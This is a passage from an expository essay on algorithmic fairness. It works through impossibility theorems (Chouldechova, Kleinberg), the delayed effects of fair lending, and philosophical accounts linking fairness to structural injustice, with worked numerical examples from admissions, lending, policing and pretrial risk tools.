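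Counterfactual fairness can be far more restrictive. Suppose an applicant has the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires this chance to equal the average chance of everyone the applicant might have been with a different race, which is possible only if all of them have the highest chance too. If changing a person's race could have led to any test score, they include everyone in the other group, and the same argument then applies to the first group. The college must therefore admit everyone with the same probability. This doesn't follow if race shifts every score by a fixed amount, as it shifted the redness of cars in the insurance example, but Nilforoshan and colleagues think such fixed shifts are rare.

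Their simulation had 100,000 applicants for 50,000 places. About a third belonged to a target group with fewer educational opportunities, and the committee saw only race and test scores. For each criterion, they found the policy with the highest value among those that satisfied it, with λ set to 1/4. In every case some other policy admitted more students from the target group and produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness, and under a path-specific criterion that forbade race from affecting decisions through education and test scores, the best permitted policy was a lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same pattern with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them.

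The theorem has limits that are easy to miss:

- It does not cover demographic parity, equal false positive rates or counterfactual predictive parity. Policies that meet these can be undominated when there are trade-offs, although the 2022 paper identifies common cases in which counterfactual predictive parity is dominated too.
- It shows that some better policy exists, not that a college without the criterion would adopt it. A committee member who valued one more target-group student above one more graduate would prefer the lottery in the table to admitting only strong applicants.
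- It does not say how much worse the dominated policy is. The loss may be tiny, and the theorem concerns exact equality, so a policy that comes close to meeting a criterion may be undominated.
- The better policy may be illegal, since it often needs a different cutoff for each race. The US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions in 2023.

### When lending more does harm

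A criterion may also have effects that appear only later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how one round of loans changes borrowers' credit scores. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). The expected change in the score of someone who gets a loan is

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)),

using the figures from their simulation, in which repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. The average change across a group is

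Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get loans. People who are refused keep the same score on average.

With these figures, a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80 percent, so it refuses some loans that would be expected to raise the borrower's score. Lending somewhat more than the bank would like raises the group's average score, but lending far more lowers it.

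Suppose a small group of 100 people contains 20 with a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, 20 with a 70 percent chance, 30 with a 50 percent chance and 30 with a 30 percent chance. A larger group of 900 contains 720 people with a 90 percent chance and 180 with a 50 percent chance. The bank maximizes its profit under each rule.

| Rule | Loans to the small group | Average change in its scores |
|---|---|---|
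| Maximum profit | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 70 | +0.75 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −7.5 |
| Best for the small group's average | 40 | +12 |

Under demographic parity, the bank would rather make bad loans to a few people in the small group than refuse profitable customers in the large one. Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can cause this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population. If the bank is stricter than borrowers' interests require, maximizing profit without either criterion never lowers a group's average score.

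Demographic parity and equal opportunity can also help a group by raising lending toward the level that is best for it. Neither criterion is safer in every case. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower, equal opportunity can avoid harm that demographic parity would cause. But equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. This happens when scores within the group vary so widely that the profit-seeking bank already approves a larger share of its reliable borrowers than of the other group's. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, both criteria are more likely to help, because the bank was lending the group too little.

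Liu and colleagues tested the model on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, limited to Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion did harm. Whether demographic parity hurt Black borrowers depended on how much the bank lost from a default relative to what it earned from a repaid loan, which is not part of the criterion.

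They suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's gain directly while limiting the bank's loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping its later effects within set limits. Both methods need a good forecast of how decisions affect people. The gain of 75 points and loss of 150 are assumptions, and considering only one round of lending leaves out a lot. For example, in a model by Zhang and colleagues, described in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), decisions also affect how many customers from each group stay.

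### What a total leaves out

The threshold rule requires a number for each harm and benefit, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about the numbers. If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the threshold is 50 percent. If it does five times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyzes a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial risk tool. The paper finds that the tool's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough, so evaluating the tool requires a value judgment even with data from a randomized trial.

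Parity criteria also imply such judgments. Suppose a court, to equalize false positive rates, detained white defendants above a risk of 10 percent and Black defendants above 20 percent. It would be acting as if detaining a Black defendant did twice as much harm as detaining a white one. That may be right, given what detention has done to Black communities, but a court with that view could state it and set its thresholds on that basis. This is a strong argument for stating the values openly, but it doesn't show that a single threshold expresses the correct ones.

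A deeper objection is that some wrongs are not losses of welfare. If childhood abuse predicts reoffending, the threshold rule requires the parole board in Hellman's example to hold prisoners longer if they were abused as children. In Beigang's example, a landlord who judges a reliable applicant by their religion wrongs the applicant, even if the applicant finds an equally good home the next day.

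Someone who judges decisions by their consequences can count such wrongs among them. But then violating a criterion might count as a bad consequence too, and the case against the criteria no longer rests on calculation alone. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this, because its committee members judge policies by adding up separate values for each admitted student. The agreement it assumes doesn't include a member who objects to unequal treatment in itself, whatever the totals.

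Averages can also hide who bears the burden. In the lending example, the policy with the best average outcome for the small group makes 40 loans, and about eight of those borrowers default and lose 150 points each. Liu and colleagues leave such individual outcomes to future work. In Broward County, everyone shares the safety gained from a single threshold, but the harmless people jailed under it are disproportionately Black. A prioritarian could give this burden more weight.

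Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest reducing the burden itself by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision. Better data would reduce mistakes, and supervision would make them less harmful. A higher threshold would spare harmless defendants of both races, but it would also release more people who go on to commit violent crimes.

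## The view that fairness depends on injustice outside the algorithm

Better data correct mistakes about people but don't undo what has already happened to them. As in the earlier case of prejudiced employers, a lender that predicts every repayment correctly may still refuse more applicants of one race because discrimination has kept them out of work. Several philosophers hold that no criterion computed from scores and outcomes can settle whether this is fair, because the answer depends on why the applicants' prospects differ or on what further refusals would do to society.

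### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. Sexist managers may give women worse reviews than their work deserves, in which case the data are wrong and better measurement would help. Or a state may underfund the schools in poor neighborhoods, so that their pupils leave with fewer skills. A test may measure those skills accurately, and then better measurement would not help. Hellman expects the first problem to shrink as data collection improves, but the second would remain.

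Hellman says that people compound an injustice when they take it or its immediate effects as a reason for a decision, and the decision deepens or prolongs the harm. A life insurer does this if it charges Amy more because her partner beat her and she is therefore more likely to die in the coming year. So does an employer that rejects Aliyah for lacking skills that her underfunded school never taught. An entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor struggling after a robbery adds to the harm of the robbery, but compounds the injustice only if the competitor's trouble was a reason for opening.

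Replacing one variable with another may not help. Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. His lender stops using income and lets a machine-learning system find other predictors, which turn out to be credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected all of these too, since the stress of it damages health and men with low pay are less likely to marry. The lender would still be refusing Darnell a loan because of what employers did to him.

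The principle gives a reason against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, nobody has to stay with a violent partner because the partner was once abused. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may help only applicants who fall slightly short. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the principle should prevail, but an insurer that was the only one to follow it might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so a law may have to bind all insurers. Decision-makers also seldom know for certain that injustice caused a correlation. Hellman replies that good evidence is enough, and that weaker evidence gives a weaker reason. This makes the principle usable, but it doesn't fix how much weight the reason should have, so two conscientious lenders with the same data could still reach opposite decisions.

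### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, shares the worry about accurate predictions but thinks it should not be based on the past. Patterned inequality is inequality that follows a socially important identity such as race or sex. Eidelson argues that it does damage that equally large unpatterned inequality would not. Once race correlates with skill, employers use race as a proxy for it. Black workers who expect this have less reason to train, and the correlation grows. Segregation adds to the damage by concentrating disadvantage among people whose prospects depend on one another.

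Even an employer that hired exactly the people who would perform best would reproduce the pattern, because people who have had worse opportunities perform worse on average. Prediction errors add to the problem. Suppose that 10 of the 50 best future performers are Black. Their records tend to differ from those of the other 40, so an algorithm will underrate some of them, and perhaps only 6 of the 50 people it picks will be Black.

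Eidelson holds that the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. But the case for an intervention depends on whether it works. If a bank relaxed its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, patterned inequality might increase. That would then be a reason to prefer the stricter criteria, despite their larger disparity. Liu and colleagues' model of delayed impact shows how lending more can have this effect.

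Eidelson's examples show where the two views differ. In one, a minimum height for prison guards, which the US Supreme Court considered in 1977, excludes far more women than men. Being short is not the result of an injustice, so the rule does not compound one, but it does keep women out of jobs. In another, a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa loses an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates. She has suffered little racial injustice, yet the decision seems as troubling as it would be for anyone else. Eidelson concludes that compounding is not a distinct wrong. In his view, Amy's insurer disturbs us because it burdens someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own, and seems to treat her abuse as acceptable. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen also attributes some of the appeal of Hellman's principle to a separate duty.

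These are good objections to using compounding as the main explanation of discrimination law, but they don't show that compounding injustice is never a wrong. In Hellman's example, a parole board holds prisoners longer because they were abused as children. They are not a visible social group, so releasing them would do little to change any pattern, but each seems to have a personal complaint. Eidelson can say that the board adds to the burdens of unlucky people, in which case a prisoner who became equally dangerous through an unavoidable illness would have the same complaint. Anyone who thinks the abused prisoner's complaint is stronger has a reason to keep Hellman's principle, although Hellman leaves open whether compounding misfortune is also wrong.

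### Situated predictive justice

Hellman and Eidelson are mainly concerned with what people do with predictions. Lazar and Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that background injustice also matters when judging the predictive model itself. Their principle is that a model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for systematically advantaged groups. (They call this predictive parity, but it is unrelated to the statistical criterion of that name.)

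Suppose software that monitors online exams for cheating classifies 90 percent of light-skinned students correctly but only 70 percent of dark-skinned students, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. If better training images would change these figures to 88 and 82, the existing model is unjust. If the only available change would produce 60 and 71, the existing model doesn't violate the principle. The principle doesn't require equal accuracy, and making the software worse for one group without helping the other never counts as an improvement, so the leveling-down objection doesn't apply. The principle doesn't specify how large a decline is disproportionate.

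This kind of justice is "situated" because it depends on facts about a particular society. A gap in performance is worse if the model learned it from an unjust past or if a powerful body such as the state endorses the model, and less serious if it has an innocent statistical cause such as infra-marginality. Lazar and Stone use this idea to answer Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, where nothing is at stake and the rooms have no history of oppression. If we add stakes and then such a history, the unequal errors start to look unfair. This reply is reasonable, but it does not refute Hedden's narrower conclusion that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness in every case.

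Lazar and Stone still want to keep models separate from decisions. They argue that engineers who adjusted predictions to produce the society they favored would bypass the democratic process. Engineers should instead test a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it.

### Friedler's two worldviews

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) connect beliefs about injustice to particular fairness criteria. They separate the qualities on which a decision should depend, such as ability, from the features that an institution can observe, such as test scores. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, a decision-maker has to assume something about how the features relate to them.

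One worldview, called "what you see is what you get", assumes that the observed features closely reflect the relevant qualities, so it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly. The other, "we're all equal", assumes that groups do not differ in those qualities, so a gap between groups in the data does not reflect a real difference in merit. On this view, demographic parity is the natural criterion. If 30 percent of each group has the ability to succeed at a college, and the college admits 30 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other, it must be turning away able members of the second.

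This is a much better argument for demographic parity than the criterion usually gets. It answers the standard complaint that even a perfect predictor would violate the criterion, because perfectly predicting biased outcomes doesn't help someone who distrusts those outcomes. But people may accept the second worldview for different reasons. They may think that the test understates one group's ability, in which case equal admission rates should produce equally good students. Or they may think that bad schools have left the group less prepared, and that a college shouldn't penalize anyone for this. Admitting equal shares would then be a moral choice, and the college should expect some of the students to need extra help. The admissions data cannot show which worldview is true, because they don't contain the underlying qualities.

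### The counterfactual independence test

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti 2025) examines whether injustice influences the evidence itself. It compares two policing systems. The first forecasts crime from historical records and sends extra patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. The second uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, the system scans nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. The first system seems less fair, even though both send police mostly to minority neighborhoods, where violent crime is concentrated, and so expose innocent residents to more stops and more police violence.

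Their explanation is that historical crime data are informative only because of injustice, while camera footage would be informative anyway. To test evidence E about an outcome O, one proceeds as follows:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes E relevant to O.
2. Decide whether this mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without it, and ask whether E would still be evidence of O.
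4. If so, E passes the test. Otherwise it fails.

Suppose a city has 100 blocks, 20 of them in a district that suffered from redlining, the practice of denying loans to minority neighborhoods. In a given week, violent crime occurs on 10 percent of those 20 blocks and 2 percent of the others, or 3.6 percent overall. Learning that a block has a long record of crime therefore raises the estimated chance of violent crime there that week from 3.6 to 10 percent. If the rate would have been 2 percent everywhere without redlining and the neglect that followed, a block's record would not change the estimate in that world, so the record fails the test. Footage of an assault passes because it would show the assault in either world.

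Loi and colleagues argue that earlier accounts miss this difference:

- The police could equalize the two systems' false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence before a forecast triggers a patrol, but the forecasts would still seem less fair.
- Counterfactual fairness condemns both systems. Had the neighborhoods' racial makeup been different, their history and crime rates would probably have been different too, and both systems would have sent fewer patrols.
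- Both systems compound injustice, by adding the harms of policing to earlier deprivation.
- Lazar and Stone's principle depends on the background injustice in a society, which is the same for both systems.
- A camera would show nothing if no crime occurred, whereas a forecast would stay the same. But police also rely on forecasts when they patrol large public events, and few people object to that.

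The third of these overlooks that Hellman's principle allows other reasons to outweigh it. Stopping an assault in progress is a far better reason to send officers than a 10 percent forecast, so Hellman could say that both systems compound injustice but only one has a good enough justification.

People go to entertainment districts at night with cash and drink too much, so crime would cluster there even in a just society. Records of past crime there therefore pass the test, and Loi and colleagues see nothing especially unfair in using them. So the same algorithm, using the same kind of data, can be acceptable in one part of a city and troubling in another, which seems right.

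But suppose the redlined district also has most of the city's bars, and would have had a crime rate of 4 percent without the injustice. Past crime would still be informative in the just world, so it passes the fourth step, although injustice accounts for six of the eight percentage points by which the district's rate exceeds that of the rest of the city. Elsewhere, Loi and colleagues reject evidence whose value depends even partly on injustice. It would be more sensible to let the police rely on the 4 percent and discount the rest, but someone would have to estimate what the rate would have been without the injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. That is plausible for a simple question, such as whether eyewitnesses would still be useful in a just society, but less so for an exact rate. One advantage of the test is that it involves imagining the world without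 an unjust policy rather than imagining a person with a different race, which some scholars think cannot be varied on its own.

In court, the test counts against risk tools that use prior arrests, addresses or employment, and in favor of evidence such as a credible threat or a stated plan to flee. In medicine, if a drug works poorly in people with diabetes, a hospital may take that into account even where injustice has made diabetes more common, because the drug would work equally poorly in a just world. But if patients with unstable housing do badly only because they miss appointments, that evidence fails the test, and the hospital should offer transport or housing help instead of withholding the drug. Evidence that fails the test is a reason not to punish or exclude people, and an additional reason to support them. A city could, for example, use the same crime forecasts to decide where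 to install street lights.

Like diabetes, childhood abuse seems to pass the test if it affects people's later behavior in much the same way in any society. The test would then give the parole board no reason to ignore the abuse, even though Hellman's principle is most persuasive in this case.

### Measuring injustice through social determinants

All these views require knowing where injustice has affected people, and race and sex are only a rough guide to that. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose measuring the social conditions directly. A social determinant is a variable that describes a shared context, such as a neighborhood or an institution, and differs between contexts largely because of social forces such as public investment. If the variable is an average over people,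 the boundaries of the group must not depend on those people's characteristics. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a ZIP code doesn't, because it is only a label. They point out that any improvement has to be made to something inside the ZIP code, such as its schools.

They use census data from California to show how much people who share a protected trait can differ. Black women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since the index they used ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage. Their medical data are stronger evidence. In one American health system with a single screening guideline, the average age at first breast cancer screening differed by more than three years between white women in poor areas and white women in rich areas. An audit by race and sex would have put all these women in one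 group.

Ignoring such conditions can also make a remedy unfair. If a college reserves places for minority applicants, fewer remain for everyone else. A majority applicant from a poor region may then need a higher score than a minority applicant from a rich one, despite having attended worse schools.

Tang and colleagues propose a measure called social determinant parity, which compares outcomes across levels of deprivation as demographic parity does across races. The two measures share a weakness, because a gap may reflect a real difference in need or risk. Tang and colleagues present theirs as a tool for ongoing diagnosis, and a gap that needs explaining is useful for that purpose.

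### Whether algorithmic fairness is a category error

A more general challenge is that fairness may not be a matter of statistics at all. Researchers often say the conflict between calibration and equal error rates shows that complete fairness is impossible. Green and Hu (2018), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call this "mistaking the map for the territory". A conflict between two statistics is a conflict between requirements of fairness only if fairness requires both. That reasoning is sound, but some of these conflicts can still do harm. In the COMPAS dispute, judges and defendants who would not reoffend had reason to care about different rates, and a court may be unable to satisfy both groups.

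Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that fairness defined as a statistical property of an algorithm has little to do with what happens to people, while fairness defined as a property of the whole system of decisions cannot be assessed by examining the algorithm alone. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge.

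Hiring software is another example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When reporters digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to a candidate's video, one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score. Employers mostly use these tools for low-paid jobs such as retail and call-center work, so the indignity of performing for a machine falls mainly on poorer people, and no criterion applied to a single tool would reveal this.

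Narayanan finds only a few cases in which treating a problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. In other cases, the institution was broken or people had no way to appeal. A Dutch system that wrongly accused people of welfare fraud led the government to resign in 2021. Still other cases raised political questions. Amazon once chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a chosen neighborhood. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholars, should decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should have to correct.

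Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organizations that set goals, write policies and decide individual cases, partly with software. Researchers would ask what appeals cost, or whether a welfare office should spend money on better predictions or on helping more people. They could also examine values that normally go unstated when a threshold is set. For example, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

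Much of this is right, but it is an argument only against treating a criterion as a definition of fairness. Fleisher and Hellman avoid the category error by treating a violation as evidence of unfairness. Narayanan, in a book with Barocas and Hardt, also calls equal error rates a meaningful measure, and describes fairness metrics in general as "at best diagnostics".

Some of Narayanan's own evidence also shows how useful such diagnostics are. The disparity in Amazon's deliveries is a failure of demographic parity. In Kentucky, introducing a risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within each county, the two groups' release rates rose by similar amounts, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in mixed urban ones. Researchers needed one comparison of rates to find the gap and another to trace it to the judges instead of the scores. Studying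 the whole institution requires more such measurements, at more points.

A comparison between groups cannot detect a wrong done equally to everyone. A hiring tool that approved half of all applicants at random would, on average, satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. An audit that reported only those measures would give a useless tool a good result, and Narayanan believes something close to this has happened in the hiring industry. Auditors can partly fix this by also testing whether a tool predicts anything, but they would have to look beyond its scores to learn whether rejected applicants can appeal.

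A criterion also cannot settle how large a disparity the public should accept, but published disparities have provided some of the facts that democratic debate needs. Narayanan reports that Amazon abandoned a résumé screener after finding that it was biased by gender, and that a British police force changed a risk tool because of concern that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods. Narayanan credits such changes to public scrutiny and the threat of legal action. It is easier to scrutinize an institution or threaten it with legal action when someone has measured what it does.

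## Whether the criteria can be satisfied together

The 2016 proofs mentioned earlier show that one algorithm usually cannot do well on all the rates at issue in the COMPAS dispute. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's proof needs only a few lines of algebra.

### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a group of N people has base rate p, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of predicted positives who are actually positive. Predictive parity requires PPV to be the same in every group.

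1. The group contains pN actual positives. The algorithm finds a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes p(1 − FNR)N correct positive predictions.
2. For every correct positive prediction there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N actual negatives. Dividing the false positives by this number gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

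The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any algorithm and for any human judge. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only thing on the right that can differ is p/(1 − p), the odds of a positive outcome. The false positive rates must then differ in the same proportion as the odds. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

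| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly predicted positive | 350 | 280 |
| Wrongly predicted positive | 233 | 187 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 31% |

In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants (1,901 to 1,795) as for white defendants (966 to 1,488). If COMPAS had had equal PPV and equal FNR for both groups, its false positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual rate was 1.91 times as high. The identity thus accounts for much of the gap ProPublica found, but it did not make a gap of that size inevitable. The gap exceeded 1.63 because COMPAS rated as higher risk 72 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, but only 52 percent of the white defendants who did.

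The conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The identity also allows a third case, which most accounts omit. A lender that approves only applicants who are certain to repay has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. If it also refuses the same share of would-be repayers in each group, it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it makes many mistaken refusals. This case is ruled out if the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted must also be equal across groups.

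### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked when a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class together. Balance for the positive class requires actual positives to have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for actual negatives. They assumed that the exact share of people with each set of features who will turn out positive is known, and they allowed scores to be assigned in any way, even partly at random. If the three conditions conflict under such favorable assumptions, they also conflict for a real algorithm that has to estimate these shares.

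The proof adds up each group's scores. Calibration makes the total equal to the number of actual positives, because ten people who score 0.8 contribute 8 to the total and include eight positives. Let x be the average score of actual negatives and y that of actual positives. For a group with base rate p,

(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require the average score of negatives, x, and the average score of positives, y, to be the same in both groups. Under calibration, each base rate gives a different line in x and y, and any two of these lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. If the groups' base rates differ, calibration and balance can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect, with every negative scoring 0 and every positive scoring 1.

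The calibrated scores of the lender with 30 applicants illustrate the two lines, where x is the average score of defaulters and y is the average score of repayers. Green applicants, with a base rate of 60 percent, had x = 0.40 and y = 0.73, which fit x = 1.5(1 − y). Blue applicants, with a base rate of 40 percent, had x = 0.27 and y = 0.60, which fit x = 0.67(1 − y). A more accurate score that was still calibrated would move both groups along their lines toward perfect prediction, but their averages would match only if prediction were perfect.

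Equal base rates are the other exception. The lines then coincide, and an algorithm can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score. But equal base rates don't guarantee that an algorithm will meet all three. In Hedden's example of the coins and rooms, base rates were equal and the scores were calibrated, yet the averages differed between the rooms.

When base rates differ, demographic parity, which here requires equal average scores across groups, is also incompatible with calibration, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. It is compatible with the two balance conditions only if positives and negatives get the same average score, which would make the score of little use.

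The conflict arises from two circumstances that Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, call imperfect prediction and base rate inequality. Both are matters of degree. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the lender keeps its scores exactly calibrated but accepts differences of up to 0.05 between the groups' averages. With base rates of 60 and 40 percent, green repayers must then average at least 0.90 and blue repayers at least 0.85, far above the 0.73 and 0.60 they averaged under the lender's algorithm.

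Weakening calibration to Eva's base rate tracking doesn't help. Stewart and colleagues write f⁺ for the average score of actual negatives and f⁻ for the average shortfall from 1 among actual positives. A group's average score then exceeds its base rate μ by

f⁺ − μ(f⁺ + f⁻).

Base rate tracking requires this excess to be the same in every group, and equalized odds, in the version for scores, requires f⁺ and f⁻ to be the same. Subtracting one group's excess from the other's gives (μ₁ − μ₂)(f⁺ + f⁻) = 0, so either the base rates are equal or both kinds of error are zero. Stewart and colleagues show that the ratio version of base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds. A defender of equalized odds who gives up calibration must therefore also give up the much weaker requirement that average scores differ only as much as base rates do.

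Measures of a program's benefit can conflict in a similar way. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that measures which seem to share an aim can be incompatible if they scale the benefit differently. Suppose that, without help, 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another would lose their homes. A program that lowers both figures by 10 percentage points helps the groups equally in absolute terms, but it removes a quarter of the first group's risk and half of the second's.

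### When the protected trait affects the outcome

Beigang proved in 2023 that counterfactual fairness can rule out both equalized odds and predictive parity. The conflict is easiest to see when the protected trait affects the outcome and the prediction uses only variables the trait does not affect.

Suppose 100 green and 100 blue people apply for loans, and half of each group is well qualified. Prejudiced employers make it harder for blue people to earn a living, so blue applicants repay less often than equally qualified green applicants. The lender approves every well-qualified applicant, which is counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's color would not change their qualifications.

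| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Well qualified: repay, default | 45, 5 | 35, 15 |
| Poorly qualified: repay, default | 25, 25 | 15, 35 |
| Share approved | 50% | 50% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5/30 = 17% | 15/50 = 30% |
| False negative rate | 25/70 = 36% | 15/50 = 30% |

Predictive parity fails because color still affects repayment among people with the same prediction. Equalized odds fails because color and qualifications, though unrelated among all applicants, both affect repayment and so are related among those who repaid. A blue applicant who repaid despite the employers' prejudice is more likely to be well qualified than a green applicant who repaid. The lender therefore refuses a smaller share of reliable blue applicants than of reliable green ones.

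With other numbers, one of these gaps might happen to be zero. Beigang rules this out by assuming faithfulness, meaning that separate causal effects don't exactly cancel each other out.

The result is a problem only for someone who holds four beliefs at once:

- A fair algorithm must be counterfactually fair.
- It must also satisfy equalized odds or predictive parity.
- Protected traits sometimes affect outcomes in the way described.
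- A fair prediction is possible even then.

The third belief is the hardest to drop, because discrimination by employers does affect people's ability to repay. Beigang drops the first by proposing causal relevance fairness, which allows a trait to affect a prediction as much as it affects the outcome. Someone who thinks applicants should not be disadvantaged by employers' prejudice has more reason to drop the second, since both statistical criteria use repayment as the standard of correctness. One could also drop the fourth and accept that every available prediction in such a society wrongs somebody, which may be true, but the lender would still have to choose one.

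### Allowing small differences

Everyone who has proposed a way to avoid the conflict between the criteria accepts the mathematics. Hedden denies that most of the criteria are requirements of fairness. Those who want to keep more than one criterion have to relax the criteria, reinterpret them or apply them to fewer people.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, begin by observing that practitioners rarely need exact equality. Depending on the use, a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable. They also note that modest differences in base rates are common. In the United States, for example, the high school graduation rate is about 10 points lower for Black and Brown students than for white students.

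When base rates differ between groups, requiring both equal accuracy and equal error rates limits how far apart the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) can be within each group. A group with base rate p has accuracy (1 − FNR)p + (1 − FPR)(1 − p). If the groups' base rates differ by d, and accuracy, FPR and FNR may each differ between groups by at most t, then the FPR and FNR within a group can differ by at most 2t/d. With no tolerance, they must be equal. If base rates differ by 10 percentage points, a tolerance of 2 points allows a gap of up to 40 points, and a tolerance of 5 points allows any gap.

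Predictive parity is harder to analyze, and Bell and colleagues explored it by computation instead of deriving a formula. Chouldechova's identity shows how much a small tolerance can do. With base rates of 50 and 40 percent, equal PPV and FNR produced false positive rates 16 points apart. If each measure may differ by 5 points, the following rates are possible:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
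|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted positives who are positive | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| False negative rate | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| False positive rate | 40.5% | 35.7% |

On five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found many models that roughly satisfied all three criteria, even with moderate differences in base rates. This is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, under which base rates can count as "nearly equal" while differing by more than the fairness measures do. Models that roughly satisfied all three criteria were often easier to find when only a few people could be selected, for example for a loan or a job interview.

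This helps a school that wants to offer tutoring and can accept small gaps. But a tolerance redistributes the inequality as well as reducing it. In the table, the group with the higher base rate now suffers more of both kinds of error. A gap that looks small can also affect many people. In Broward County, five percent of the Black defendants who had no new arrest is 90 people.

When places are scarce, a gap between groups can also look smaller than it is. If an algorithm predicts very few people positive, false positive rates are low in every group, so the difference between them must be small too. For example, the stricter cutoff for COMPAS shrinks the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio between the rates. Whoever sets a tolerance has to decide whether to measure the gap in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two measures can lead to different thresholds.

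A combination of rates may be consistent with the identity even if a lender doesn't have the data to build a model that achieves it.

### The largest compatible sets

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, keep exact equality and ask how many criteria an algorithm can meet at once. They consider seven, each of which requires one number to be the same in every group:

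- the share predicted positive (demographic parity)
- the false negative rate (equal opportunity)
- the false positive rate
- the share of predicted positives who are positive (predictive parity)
- the share of predicted negatives who are positive, called the false omission rate
- accuracy
- the number of false negatives divided by the number of false positives, called treatment equality

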